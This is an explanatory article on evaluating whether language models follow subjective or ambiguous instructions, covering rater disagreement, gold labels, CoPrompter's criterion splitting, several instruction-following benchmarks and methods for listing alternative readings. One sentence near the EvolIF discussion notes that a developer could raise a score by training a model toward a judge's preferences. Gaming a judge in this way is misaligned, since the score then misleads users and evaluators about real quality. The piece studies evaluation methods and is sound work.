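# Evaluating Model Alignment on Subjective Instructions with Several Valid Readings

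## Why some instructions have more than one valid reading

Evaluating a language model often means checking whether its output did what the instruction asked. Researchers call the match between output and instruction *alignment*, a narrower sense than the word has in debates about the goals of AI systems. A word counter can check whether an output follows an instruction such as "write 200 words". But people also ask for text that is "concise", "engaging" or "easy to remember", and two careful readers can disagree about whether the same output meets such a request.

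*CoPrompter* (Joshi, Shahid and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who wants a language model to write blog posts on personal finance. The conclusion of each post must contain three takeaways that offer actionable advice and are "easy for readers to remember". Anyone can count the takeaways, but CoPrompter, an Adobe tool that helps people test their instructions, offers two interpretations of "easy to remember". On the first, a takeaway must use simple language and ideas, as in "Use a budget to track your expenses". On the second, it needs repetition or a mnemonic device, such as the 50/30/20 rule (50% of income for needs, 30% for wants, 20% for savings). Both readings are valid, but the budget sentence passes only on the first because it has no rhyme, number pattern or other hook.

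In these evaluations, a *criterion* is a single requirement from the instruction, phrased as a question about the output, such as "Is each takeaway easy for readers to remember?" A *reading* is one interpretation of a criterion that is specific enough to score outputs against. The criteria and the scoring rules make up the *rubric*. People who apply the rubric are *raters*, and a language model that applies it to another model's output is a *judge*. When several raters score the same item, evaluators usually combine their answers, often by majority vote, into a *gold label*, a single rating that is treated as correct.

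Applying a rubric is a form of measurement, as Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) argue in *Data Annotation as Measurement*. Its *reliability* is whether repeating the measurement, or changing who makes it, gives the same result, and its *validity* is whether it captures what it is meant to capture. Suppose raters decided that a takeaway is easy to remember whenever it has fewer than ten words. They would agree almost perfectly, today and next month, but they would pass many short sentences that no reader could recall an hour later. Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications on annotation (the labelling or scoring of data) and interviewed ten researchers who had done it. Most teams relied on agreement as their main sign of quality, although several interviewees knew that agreement does not establish correctness.

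### Four reasons why competent raters differ

Published lists of the causes of disagreement vary. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) reviews several, including one that separates sloppiness, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. Harvey and colleagues count five sources, among them raters from the wrong population, such as an AI system that stands in for people in a study of human preferences. Most disagreement over instructions to a language model comes from ambiguity, vagueness, different standards or tastes, and error.

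An instruction is *ambiguous* when its wording or context leaves open which of several meanings the writer intended. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues, 2024) describes a task in which raters must say whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may answer no, taking the word as an affectionate name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team. A Dutch rater may know it as a slur from the Second World War and answer yes. Neither rater is careless, because the task doesn't specify whose understanding of the word to use.

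An instruction can have more than one valid reading even when its wording is not strictly ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) distinguishes a phrase with several meanings from a phrase with one general meaning that leaves details open. "Aunt" covers a mother's sister and a father's sister without being ambiguous between them, and "easy to remember" arguably just means "takes little effort to recall", by whatever route. The open details can still matter. The same entry gives the example of ordering filet mignon, a phrase that leaves open whether the meat is raw. A restaurant customer who gets it raw can rightly complain, though a butcher's customer can't. Similarly, the writer of an instruction may have had one version in mind and may reject another that the words allow. For evaluation, the useful sense of "ambiguous" is therefore the loose one that Guerdan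 and colleagues use: any instruction with too little information to identify a unique interpretation.

Suppose the writer settles on reading 1, simple language. "Spend less than you earn" passes and a sentence about rebalancing tax-advantaged asset allocations fails, but "Diversify your investments" is a borderline case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* says a term is *vague* to the extent that it has borderline cases, and "simple" has plenty. A writer can clear up an ambiguity by saying which meaning she had in mind, but that won't settle a borderline case. Someone who announces that "child" means anyone under eighteen has made a new rule and departed from ordinary usage. Vagueness therefore requires a decision, such as failing investment terms unless the post explains them, and that decision will be somewhat arbitrary.

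Raters can also understand a criterion and still disagree about what satisfies it. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer et al., 2026) calls an input *polyphonic* when it allows several valid perspectives, whether or not its meaning is clear. Its example is "I hate boomers", which everyone understands, although people disagree over whether a generation can be a target of hate speech. Taste is an everyday source of such disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had compared or scored pairs of model responses, and found diverging preferences in over 30% of the examples. It then sorted samples of these disagreements by cause, allowing more than one cause each. Differences over length and detail contributed to 38% of the sampled disagreements in one dataset and 44% in the other. Requests open to more than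 one interpretation contributed to 20% and 22%. One such request was "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a kind of database). One response described its robustness in the first person, while the other produced a command prompt and waited for input.

Sometimes people understand a text the same way and differ only in how severe it must be for a label to apply. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) analyses social media posts that some raters labelled "hate speech" and others "offensive", along with the words each rater highlighted as the reason for their choice. Raters who chose different labels overlapped in their highlighting about as much as raters who chose the same label (an average of 0.586 versus 0.568, where 1 means identical). We would expect this if the raters understood the post the same way but had different thresholds for hate speech. The overlap does not prove it,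 though, because a careless rater will also highlight the most obvious slur.

Automated judges differ in strictness too. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), pairs of language models rated the same responses, and a filter removed about a quarter of 25,600 responses because the two ratings disagreed. GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating in 99.61% of the removed cases, which is too one-sided to be random error.

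*Error* covers the remaining cases, in which the rater misread the output, forgot the instruction or clicked the wrong button. It can be hard to distinguish from leniency. In one case from *Judging the Judges*, the rubric required a clear statement that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow. The response concluded that overriding the refusal could be justified, but GPT-4o-mini still rated it highly. The researchers attributed this to strictness because the rubric was explicit. It seems more like a mistake, since even a lax standard wouldn't let a response meet a requirement by asserting its opposite.

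### When to overrule a rater

Of the four causes, only error justifies overruling a rater. A rater who fails the budget sentence because it has no mnemonic has correctly applied a legitimate reading. An evaluator who changes that answer to a pass is substituting their own reading and reporting the result as if the raters had agreed.

Even if the writer of an instruction meant simple language, a rater who read it differently was not wrong, because she answered the question she was given. If the wording failed to convey what the writer meant, the evaluator should fix it and ask again. The old answer is still worth keeping because it accurately records how a competent person understood the old criterion, and the model had to work from the same wording.

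A rater who counts two takeaways where there are three can't defend her answer as a valid reading, and will presumably withdraw it once someone points out the third. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) uses roughly this idea to identify errors. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first sentence made the second true, false or neither, and wrote a one-sentence reason for every label. A month or more later, they judged whether each reason made sense, including their own, without seeing who had written it. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own reason for it.

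In one pair, the first sentence put the price of newspaper preprints as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the second put it as high as $5. An annotator answered "false" because 5 cents is not $5, but rejected that reason on a second look. The first sentence gives only the lower end of the price range, so it doesn't rule out $5. The annotators stood by about 89% of their 1,933 reasons, and after the errors were removed, each pair still had 1.5 different labels on average, down from about 1.8. By the annotators' own judgment, most of the variation was not error. This test is a little lenient, since people defend their own mistakes, and colleagues accepted only 83% of the same reasons. It could also be too strict, if someone else's good argument persuaded an annotator to give up a defensible view.

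Error seems to account for a minority of the disagreement in the kind of data that model developers use. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) attributes fewer than 25% of the disagreements in Zhang and colleagues' two datasets, described in *Diverging Preferences*, to pure annotation error. Even that estimate may be too high, because the relevant category in *Diverging Preferences*, at 14% and 24%, covers flaws in the models' responses. Raters may have overlooked these flaws, but they may also have noticed them and weighed them differently.

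Misdiagnosing low agreement harms annotators as well as data. Harvey and colleagues cite research on annotation managers who mistook low agreement for error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators. If the instructions caused the disagreement, new annotators will disagree just as much.

### What a single gold label assumes

Anyone who scores against a gold label assumes that each item has one correct answer and that the raters' combined votes find it. This is reasonable for the number of takeaways. But for memorability, the vote picks whichever reading happened to be more popular among the raters, and a model that followed the other reading loses the point.

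Guerdan and colleagues formalize this. The usual score is P(Ŷ = Y), the probability that the model's answer Ŷ equals the gold label Y. They call P(Ŷ ∈ V) true performance, where V is the set of answers that are correct on at least one reasonable interpretation. For the Cheesehead item, V contains both yes and no, so either answer is correct.

In a hypothetical test, a model answers 100 yes-or-no items and matches the gold label on 70. Twenty of the items have two reasonable answers, and 8 of the model's 30 misses are among them. Those 8 answers are also reasonable, so the model's true score is 78. An evaluator who knew that 20 items had two reasonable answers, but not which ones, could still place the true score between 70 and 90. Guerdan and colleagues propose bounds for evaluators who can identify such items and for those who cannot, and the bounds are much narrower in the first case.

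In their experiment, scoring against the gold label underestimated true performance, and the gap grew as the share of indeterminate items rose. As long as the gold label is itself a reasonable answer, accepting more answers can only raise the score. Because the data were synthetic, the experiment doesn't show how large the effect is in practice. The framework also covers only forced-choice tasks, in which the respondent must pick exactly one option, and not open-ended writing such as a blog post. But the basic unfairness applies there too. If the gold label for the budget sentence is "not easy to remember", a model that wrote the sentence in good faith under reading 1 is penalized for a choice the instruction left open.

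There is some evidence that judges score models lower when they ask what an unclear request means. Among the most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that uses an automated judge, Zhang and colleagues found six cases where a model asked for clarification, and the model that asked lost five of them. Six is a small number, but a separate test had a similar result. Replies that asked for clarification averaged 6.94 out of 10 from a judge, while replies that covered several interpretations at once averaged 8.48, although both are legitimate ways to handle an unclear request.

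Gold labels can still be useful. Some of the researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed believed their items were genuinely ambiguous but still needed one label per item for the next stage of their work. Some tasks also behave as if they had a single shared truth. Problems arise when people assume this without checking, and *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers a method for checking whether it holds for a given task.

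### Ill-defined tasks

Zhou and Shbita (2026), in *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models*, call a task ill-defined when its goals, constraints or evaluation criteria are underspecified, ambiguous or inherently subjective, so that no fixed objective standard can determine success. Their main example is following a complex instruction, because many different outputs may be acceptable.

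An evaluation could avoid this ambiguity by scoring only what code can check, as IFEval does with formatting rules such as limits on length or on the use of a certain letter. These checks are perfectly reliable, but they are not a valid measure of whether a model can write the story the user asked for. Zhou and Shbita show that a dummy program that ignored every instruction and always printed something like "AAA" scored 17.55 on IFEval, not far below the 19.72 scored by GPT-2, a very old language model.

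The other option is to have a judge score the subjective questions, but those scores are hard to interpret. In one item from ComplexBench, another benchmark, the model must answer questions about ancient Chinese classics at length and reply to questions about other books with "I am still learning about this question". If it gives that reply to a question about *Journey to the West*, it may lack the knowledge that the book is a classic, or it may have failed to follow the instruction, and the score is the same either way. With a criterion like "easy to remember", the model may also have followed a reading the evaluator did not have in mind.

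Relying on an average score can also lead someone to discard an improvement. When Zhou and Shbita adjusted the prompts for a task that turns descriptions into diagrams, one small model's score for the logic of its diagrams rose from 67.71 to 80.58, but its combined score fell.

For a sounder evaluation, the evaluator first splits the instruction into criteria and separates those the text settles from those that need judgment. For those that need judgment, she writes out the possible readings with examples, collects ratings from several people, measures how far they agree, and lets them mark every answer they find reasonable. She checks whether any automated judge agrees with those people and is consistent across repeated ratings. She then rewrites the criteria that raters or judges understood differently and works out which reading the model follows. She combines the results into a score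 or a verdict only after these steps.

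## Splitting an instruction into criteria and sorting objective from subjective

An instruction for a blog post may cover its length, topic, tone and the contents of its last paragraph. A single pass or fail for the whole post wouldn't show which of these the model missed, and it would mix questions that have a definite answer with questions that don't. An *objective criterion*, such as the number of takeaways, is one that code or a plain reading of the text can settle. A *subjective criterion*, such as whether the takeaways are easy to remember, is one that competent readers can understand or apply differently without being wrong.

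### Turning guidelines into questions

CoPrompter automates the splitting. The user pastes in guidelines, and GPT-4o first condenses them into a task objective of fewer than ten words, such as "Generate a blog on wealth management." The tool gives GPT-4o this objective again when it writes the questions, because a fragment like "it should be brief" means little on its own.

Next, the model breaks the guidelines into *atomic instructions*, each with a single requirement. Joshi and colleagues tell it to keep the user's exact wording and to continue until no instruction can be split further. "Write a brief, friendly introduction" becomes "write an introduction," "make it brief," and "make it friendly." A friendly but long introduction then fails one of the three criteria, and the user can see which one.

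The model then rewrites each atomic instruction as a question and adds the expected answer, which can be yes, no, a number or a range such as 200 to 300 words. It gives each question a priority (main task, subtask or format) and tags it as subjective or objective and as content or style. For subjective questions, it also generates several readings with examples. The user can edit, delete or add questions before the tool scores anything.

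Splitting an instruction can change what it requires, as some of Joshi and colleagues' examples show. In their finance example, the guideline calls for advice on wealth management, "such as budgeting or choosing suitable investment options", but the resulting question is "Does the list of takeaways include actionable advice for choosing suitable investment options?" A post with three good budgeting tips satisfies the guideline but gets a "no" on the question. Another question covers whether the takeaways are bulleted, whether there are three of them and whether they appear in the conclusion, so a "no" could mean that the bullets are missing or that there are only two takeaways. Elsewhere, the instruction "Use charts or diagrams to illustrate the methodology where possible" becomes a question about whether the response uses them "effectively", an added word that makes a fairly objective criterion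 subjective.

Expert review doesn't catch every such change. Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, had a language model draft yes-or-no questions from the instructions for two human-resources tools, and subject experts then checked the drafts. One tool, which writes performance reviews, is instructed to focus on observable behaviour "rather than personality traits", but the question on the final list is "Does the strengths summary account for personality traits?" On the most natural reading, a review that follows the instruction gets a "no", but the scoring formula counts every "yes" as compliance. CoPrompter's stored answers would prevent this mistake, since the expected answer for a prohibition can be "no". For the other mistakes, it helps to read each question next to the sentence it came from and imagine an output that satisfies one and fails the other.

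### Which questions code can answer

CoPrompter checks three kinds of criteria. Ordinary code checks *measurable* criteria, such as word counts, sentence counts and the presence of a keyword. A judge model (GPT-4o again) checks *descriptive* criteria, answering yes or no and giving a reason. *Layered* criteria need both. For example, if the conclusion must have fewer than 50 words, a model first picks out the conclusion, which code can't do reliably, and code then counts the words.

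Joshi and colleagues describe this design, but the prompt they print for layered checks also asks the model to do the counting. Such a check should have the model return the passage and leave the counting to code, because the judges in Shergadwala's experiment often cited different word counts for the same text across runs.

Finding the passage to measure can take judgment. Suppose a post has no headings, its last paragraph has 40 words, and the one before it, which begins "So what should you do?", has 35. The post meets the word limit for its conclusion only if the conclusion is the last paragraph alone, not both. Code can count the words exactly, but someone has to decide which paragraphs to count. Requiring a heading above the conclusion would solve the problem.

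Even a word count depends on conventions, such as whether "long-term" is one word or two and whether headings count. Code applies the same convention every time, so the check is reliable, and the choice of convention only matters for outputs close to the word limit.

Many objective criteria can't be checked by simple code. Anyone who reads a post can tell whether it is about wealth management, but a keyword search would miss a post that never uses the phrase and accept a cooking post that mentions it once. Whether a criterion is objective is therefore a separate question from whether code can check it, and CoPrompter has separate tags for the two.

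### What prompt engineers made of the tags

Before building the tool, Joshi and colleagues surveyed 28 prompt engineers, who write and refine instructions for language models at work. Eighteen of the 28 usually put five or more instructions in a prompt, and ten of those used more than ten. Half needed over ten attempts to get a prompt right. Asked what went wrong, 25 said the model overlooked some instructions and 18 said it misinterpreted them. These counts come from the paper's appendix, because the percentages in its main text add up to more than 100.

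The survey gives only weak support for the idea that subjective wording is a major cause of trouble. Joshi and colleagues write that subjective instructions often led to misalignment, but only seven respondents named them as a source of problems, compared with 19 for complex, elaborate instructions and 15 for format instructions. The low number could understate the problem, because only half of the respondents usually gave instructions about style. Users may also never realize that the model took "engaging" in a different sense from theirs, whereas a missing bullet list is easy to notice.

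Eight prompt engineers then tried the finished tool in sessions of 75 to 90 minutes. Each wrote 12 to 20 instructions for AI-generated articles on a topic of their choice and reviewed the questions that CoPrompter produced. Seeing the questions helped them notice what they had left out. One asked for a poem at the end of the article, and another added a check for invented facts.

Participants reworded questions only after seeing scored responses, never on their first pass. One participant started with a question about whether the article engaged photographers of all ages and backgrounds. After reading some outputs, this person replaced it with one about whether the article explained the app's relevance to older photographers and highlighted features for younger ones. It therefore helps to read a few outputs before deciding which criteria are objective.

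One participant could not tell the objective and subjective tags apart, and another pointed out that "it should sound exciting" could be about content as well as style. Joshi and colleagues concluded that the tool needed clearer explanations. The definition may also be at fault, because a term counts as subjective if people can interpret it in multiple ways, which is true of almost any phrase. Even the instruction they present as unambiguously objective asks for three "specific" takeaways, and readers could easily disagree about how specific "save more each month" is.

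Participants rated the tool's usability at 81.25 out of 100, well above the software average of 68, and all of them accepted the list of questions after editing it. But the study did not compare GPT-4o's tags with human ones, so the tags' error rate is unknown. Tagging a subjective criterion as objective is the worse error, because the user sees no alternative readings and the judge applies its own without anyone noticing. The opposite error only gives the user a few unnecessary interpretations to read.

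### Objective in form, objective in meaning, and subjective

Shergadwala proposes a finer taxonomy, Scoped Instruction Decomposition. It divides objective instructions into *syntactic* ones, which concern form, and *semantic* ones, which have a true-or-false answer but require reading comprehension to check. "Use at most 200 words" is syntactic. "State only facts that appear in the employee's record" would be semantic. *Subjective* instructions depend on how someone interprets qualities such as tone and style, and have no universal right answer.

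Shergadwala recommends using code to check everything it can verify and model judges for the rest. The same judge may then score both semantic and subjective criteria. If it accepts a review with an invented project, it has made an error that the evaluator can correct. But if it rates a review's tone as constructive and a manager disagrees, both may be right. The evaluator therefore needs to know which kind of criterion is involved before deciding what to do about a disputed verdict.

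The taxonomy also separates unconditional instructions, which always apply, from conditional ones of the form "if X, do Y". Shergadwala leaves the conditional ones out of the evaluation. One of them says that if an employee is ready for promotion, the review must include a sentence about readiness for greater responsibility. If that sentence is missing, a judge who sees only the review cannot tell whether the employee was not ready or the model wrongly left the sentence out, because the review could be word for word the same in both cases. Shergadwala calls this problem "counterfactual blindness".

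A judge that can also check whether X was true does not have this problem. The judge's prompt in *The Stability Trap* includes the original instructions with the employee's data filled in, and that data covers promotion readiness, so the judge could have scored the promotion rule. The argument justifies excluding a conditional instruction only when the condition depends on something the judge has no access to.

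*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) scores conditional rules. The benchmark tests coding agents, which are models that edit files and run commands over many steps, and it keeps the logs and changed files from each run. If a rule requires a validation step whenever a configuration file changes, these records show whether the file changed. When a rule never comes into play during a run, the benchmark marks it "not applicable" and leaves that verdict out of the score. Otherwise, the run would have to count as a pass or a fail, even though it didn't test whether the agent follows the rule. Across 12 models, the agents followed conditional rules 79.7% of the time.

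### A test for sorting

The line between objective and subjective criteria can shift even within one paper. The instructions for the performance-review tool forbid "absolute terms like 'always' and 'never'". Shergadwala describes both this ban and the use of active voice as semantic constraints, but the final lists put active voice under objective and the ban under subjective. This is probably because the prompt for drafting subjective questions covers anything that refers to tone or style, and the ban is about style. Even so, two people will rarely disagree about whether the word "never" appears in a review.

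A word list could check much of this criterion, but not all of it, because "like" leaves room for other terms and readers may disagree about whether "completely" or "every time" counts. The list would also flag a "never" inside a project description that another rule requires the tool to copy exactly.

Some criteria on the objective list are doubtful too. The second tool writes career statements, and its headline must begin with an active verb that describes a future state, such as "Leading". But "Leading teams through change" could describe either the future or the worker's present job. Shergadwala acknowledges that verifiability is often a spectrum and relies on experts to classify the difficult cases.

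A more useful test is whether two careful people who know the language and have the text and all relevant inputs could still disagree after comparing notes. If they could, the criterion is subjective. Comparing notes removes mistakes such as a miscount, but someone who thinks a slogan is dull will probably still think so after hearing the case for it. If the two people would end up agreeing, the criterion is objective, and the remaining question is whether code can check it.

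One of CoPrompter's test users wrote guidelines for an article on home security products. The table applies the test to some of them.

| Criterion | Could two careful readers still differ? | Type | Who or what checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the article have at least 100 words? | No | Objective | Code |
| Is it about home security products? | Hardly ever | Objective | One rater or a judge |
| Does it end with a call to action? | Hardly ever | Objective | One rater or a judge |
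| Is the call to action strong? | Yes, they may have different standards | Subjective | Several raters |
| Does it avoid excessive jargon? | Yes, over which words are jargon and how many are too many | Subjective | Several raters |
| Is it interesting to read? | Yes, as a matter of taste | Subjective | Several raters |

The user had written the third and fourth criteria as one instruction, to end with a "strong" call to action. Splitting it leaves less to argue about, because anyone would count a missing call to action as a failure. The ban on absolute terms also splits into a word search for "always" and "never" and a question about whether the response uses other terms that are equally absolute. Some instructions don't split as well. Code could fully check only one of the ten sentences in this user's guidelines, the one about length, so an evaluation limited to code would leave out nearly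 everything the user asked for.

The test's weakness is that the evaluator has to imagine the two people, and she may imagine them both agreeing with her. It is safer to have two real colleagues score a handful of outputs separately and then discuss their differences. Whether a criterion is objective can also depend on the output. If one bullet contains two pieces of advice, people can disagree about the number of takeaways, even though that criterion is objective for almost every other post.

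### What benchmarks do with subjective constraints

In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) try to remove subjective constraints from a benchmark that tests whether models keep following instructions over 50-turn conversations. The constraints come from real conversations between people and AI systems. To decide whether a constraint was subjective, they paired it with 100 tasks, had small models write responses that were supposed to follow it, and asked three model judges whether each response did. They kept the constraint if all three judges gave the same answer for at least 70% of the tasks.

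This procedure measures whether three language models give the same judgment, not whether a constraint is subjective. The models may agree because they share a reading that many people would reject, or because the responses contain no borderline cases. For example, nearly any judge would count a response as "snarky" if every sentence is sarcastic. Canaverde and colleagues give "Write a creative response" as the kind of constraint they want to remove, but their final pool includes "Write in a creative and new way", "All responses must be snarky" and "Make the answer absurd and hilarious".

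Judges can also reach the 70% threshold by chance. If each of the three judges said yes to 90% of the responses at random, all three would say yes 0.9³ = 72.9% of the time and no 0.1³ = 0.1% of the time, for a total agreement of 73%. Another filter offers some protection, because it keeps a constraint only if every judge marks at least 70% of the responses written *without* the constraint as failing to meet it. A judge that said yes to almost everything would cause that filter to reject the constraint.

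SEQUOR therefore measures how well models follow constraints on which these judges mostly agree. Average accuracy with a single constraint fell by 26 percentage points between the first turn and the last, but this doesn't show whether models also lose track of the requests on which the judges split. Those may be the requests where a user most needs the model to remember what she meant. The test of the judges has a similar gap. They scored answers that a model had written either to satisfy a constraint or to violate it, and the judge that Canaverde and colleagues chose was right 93.55% of the time. Such answers are easier to judge than the partial successes that occur in ordinary conversation.

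Huang and colleagues sort the 642 rules in their library into three classes: deterministic rules that code can check, rules that a judge can check with a written rubric, and rules about subjective qualities, such as aesthetic fluency, that only people can check. They do not score the subjective rules, so Harness-IF scores do not measure whether people would find the agent's writing pleasant to read.

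The middle category is less objective than this arrangement suggests. One of its examples is concise explanatory prose, which a judge scores against a rubric with pass and fail conditions. "Concise" is clearly subjective, and the rubric makes it scorable by choosing one reading, so the benchmark measures only whether agents satisfy that reading.

Even with written rubrics, the verdicts still depended on the judge. Code alone decided 13.3% of the pass-or-fail verdicts, and a judge had a part in the rest. When Huang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge for a sample of verdicts, the two models agreed on 62.1% of the 116 cases in which both gave a clear answer. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.163. The sample is small, and some of the disagreement must be error. Still, the rules that remained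 after the human-only ones were left out probably did not all have settled answers.

Another weakness of objective criteria is that a model may meet them by default rather than by following the instruction. An agent that always writes a summary will pass a rule that requires one. Huang and colleagues therefore calculated a separate score for rules that go against models' default behavior. All 12 models scored lower on these rules, by 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points. An evaluator can run a simpler version of this check by removing one criterion from the instruction and seeing whether the outputs still meet it.

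EvolIF, another instruction-following benchmark, gives its subjective constraints to a model judge. This has the advantage of keeping requests about tone and style in the score, but the score then reflects only the judge's reading of each constraint. A developer could also raise a model's score by training it to write the way the judge prefers, and users might not notice any improvement.

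## Writing out the alternative readings with examples

A judge that scores a post for its "engaging tone" applies some reading of the phrase, even if nobody has chosen one. To choose one deliberately, the evaluator needs a short list of candidate readings. The list needs examples because a description such as "simple language" is also open to interpretation.

### How CoPrompter proposes readings

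When CoPrompter tags a criterion as subjective, it prompts GPT-4o to pick out the subjective phrase and propose several distinct readings of it that people or automated systems could apply consistently. For each reading, GPT-4o also writes one example that passes and one that fails.

Joshi and colleagues illustrate two readings of "easy to remember" with a passing and a failing example of each. On the simple-language reading, the budget sentence passes and one that begins "Utilize a comprehensive financial management system" fails. On the mnemonic reading, the 50/30/20 rule passes and advice to "allocate your income into various categories" fails. A user who has never thought about the difference can compare the four sentences and see which ones she would want in her blog.

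The model then rates the similarity of the readings from 1 (very different) to 5 (very similar) and gives a reason, so that the user can filter out near-duplicates. But the prompt specifies one score for the whole list, so if two of three readings are nearly the same, the score doesn't show which one to drop. Rating each pair would be better.

Some of the proposed readings differ only in strictness. CoPrompter suggests that a "concise summary" could mean two to three lines or ten to fifteen. These are two cutoffs for one vague term, and a model could keep proposing others, such as six lines. For a term like this, choosing a cutoff is more useful than listing readings.

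### Finding the readings a model leaves out

Language models tend to propose only the most obvious readings. *Disambiguate First Parse Later* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) studies this problem in questions to databases. In one example, a user asks for the rating of each hotel. If the database holds both star ratings and guest review scores, the user might want either or both, and each reading requires a different SQL query.

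In their system, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, first lists every reading it can find. Another copy of the model, trained for this purpose, takes the question and the list and either adds the missing readings or marks the list as complete. A separate model turns each reading into a query. The system can then run the queries and remove duplicate readings, since two readings whose queries return the same results differ only in wording.

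To train the copy that fills the gaps, Saparina and Lapata needed to know which readings the initial list had missed. They prepared about 5,000 questions, each with two known correct queries, and compared the results of those queries with the results of the model's own. If a correct query had no match, they trained the copy to add its reading.

On AmbiQT, a benchmark of ambiguous database questions, the extra step raised the share of questions for which every correct query was found from 26.0% to 53.2%. On Ambrosia, which has other types of ambiguity and was not used in training, the share rose only from 16.9% to 18.8%. Some of the remaining failures came from the model that writes the queries. Even when given the correct readings for Ambrosia, it wrote every correct query for only 49.0% of the questions. Finding one correct reading was much easier, and the initial list alone included one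 for about 82% of the questions in both benchmarks.

Saparina and Lapata also asked the original model to review its own list, keep the valid readings and add any others. Full coverage fell to 13.9% on AmbiQT and 5.9% on Ambrosia, partly because the model discarded valid readings. An evaluator who uses a model to extend a list should probably let it add readings but leave deletions to people.

### Training a model to give readings and answers together

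*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) combines these steps in one model. In one example, a user reads a passage about the history of Silesia, asks when Bohemia ruled there, and then asks, "What other state ruled it?" The model should pair each reading with its answer. The answer is Greater Moravia if the user means the state before Bohemia, the early Polish state if she means the state after it, and the Holy Roman Empire if she means the ruler in the 14th century.

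Saparina and Lapata used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries responses and receives a reward for good ones. For an ambiguous question, the reward is *recall*, the number of correct answers found divided by the number that exist. For a question with a single correct answer, the reward is *precision*, the number of correct answers found divided by the number of answers given. A model that finds two of the three states receives 2/3, even if it also lists a wrong one. A model that answers a clear question correctly but adds two wrong answers receives 1/3.

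The reward depends only on the answers, so the training data does not need written readings. This makes the data cheaper to collect, because multiple answers often arise naturally when annotators disagree.

The base model was Qwen3 4B, another small open model. On Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about passages, training raised full coverage of the ambiguous questions from 45.5% to 61.0%. On Ambrosia, it rose from 3.8% to 74.1%, compared with 30.5% for the earlier system on the same test questions. Training on Ambrosia also raised the figure on AmbiQT from 9.3% to 49.1%. A revised version of the paper adds GPT-5.4, a much larger OpenAI model from March 2026, which found every answer for only 16.0% of the ambiguous Ambrosia questions at its highest reasoning setting. Newer models may do better, but prompting a strong model to list all the readings evidently doesn't ensure that it will.

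The trained model often finds ambiguity where there is none. On the Abg-CoQA questions with one correct answer, only 40.7% of its answers were correct, almost the same as before training. Saparina and Lapata accept this because they consider an unnecessary reading less harmful than silently committing to a wrong one. That seems right for a list that a person will review, since deleting a bad reading is easier than thinking of a missing one.

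A correct answer can be paired with a reading that doesn't make sense, so Saparina and Lapata had three annotators judge whether each reading supported or explained its answer. The annotators checked 80 reading-answer pairs from Abg-CoQA and 92 from Ambrosia, drawn from 30 ambiguous examples in each dataset. They judged that the reading supported or explained the answer in 90.0% of cases for Abg-CoQA and 91.7% for Ambrosia.

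These figures show that the readings fit the answers, but not that the readings are fair interpretations of the question or that they differ from one another. The annotators could approve a pair even if the answer was wrong. Some readings were as generic as "The question is ambiguous". In one response about horror films and thrillers with a budget of 20 million, four of the five readings meant the same thing.

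Asking a model for a list of readings works better than asking it the same question repeatedly. When Saparina and Lapata sampled ten separate answers from the untrained model for each ambiguous Ambrosia question, they never obtained a full set of correct answers. The model kept returning to the same reading. When it writes a single list, the readings it has already proposed are in its context.

### Why "engaging tone" is harder

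Both methods rely on a known list of correct answers. Saparina and Lapata use it to train the models and calculate coverage. They can also remove duplicate database readings by running the queries. The database or passage also limits what a question can mean. A hotel database with two kinds of rating allows only a few readings of "rating".

"Engaging tone" has no complete list of readings. It could mean conversational, funny, dramatic or full of direct questions to the reader, and an evaluator who has found four readings can't tell whether they are 40% or 80% of the total. There could also be many readings. Saparina and Lapata limit their model to five per question and acknowledge that this may be too few for open-ended questions. Even in AmbigQA, a set of factual questions, about 7% of the questions have more than five readings, and one has 41.

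*AmbigNLG* (2024) deals with instructions for writing text, and describes clarification as narrowing the set of valid outputs towards the ones the user wants, which doesn't require a list of correct readings. It identifies six common types of ambiguity from 100 tasks: context, keywords, length, planning, style and theme. An evaluator can use these types to look for readings she has missed, though they can't establish that she has found them all. For example, "engaging" might be about style (jokes), planning (an opening question), length (short paragraphs) or theme (a personal story).

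Comparing readings by their results still works. The result of a database query is a table, and the equivalent for a writing criterion is the set of outputs that pass it.

### Four checks on a list of readings

An evaluator without an answer key can still check that each listed reading is a fair interpretation of the words, that the readings differ in which outputs pass, that the list covers what real users mean, and that the examples vary only in the feature at issue.

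A reading is *fair* if the instruction's author could have meant it and a competent reader could have taken it from the words. This can be tested by replacing the original phrase with the reading. "Each takeaway should use simple language" is a plausible version of the finance instruction, but a ten-word limit is not, because "easy to remember" doesn't mean "short". Whether a reading is fair also depends on context. Fifteen lines is concise for a summary of a fifty-page report but not for a summary of a one-page memo.

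Two readings that pass exactly the same outputs are one reading in different words. To check for this, the evaluator can score every example under every reading, including those the example wasn't written for. The table shows these scores for shortened versions of CoPrompter's four sentences.

| Takeaway | Simple language | Mnemonic device |
|---|---|---|
| "Use a budget to track your expenses" | Pass | Fail |
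| "Utilize a comprehensive financial management system" | Fail | Fail |
| The 50/30/20 rule | Pass | Pass |
| "Allocate your income into various categories" | Borderline | Fail |

The budget sentence passes on the simple-language reading and fails on the mnemonic one, but no example in the table does the reverse. A judge could therefore conclude that a mnemonic takeaway must also be simple. Adding a sentence such as "Mind the three Ds: duration, drawdown and diversification" would prevent this, because it is easy to remember but uses words most readers would have to look up.

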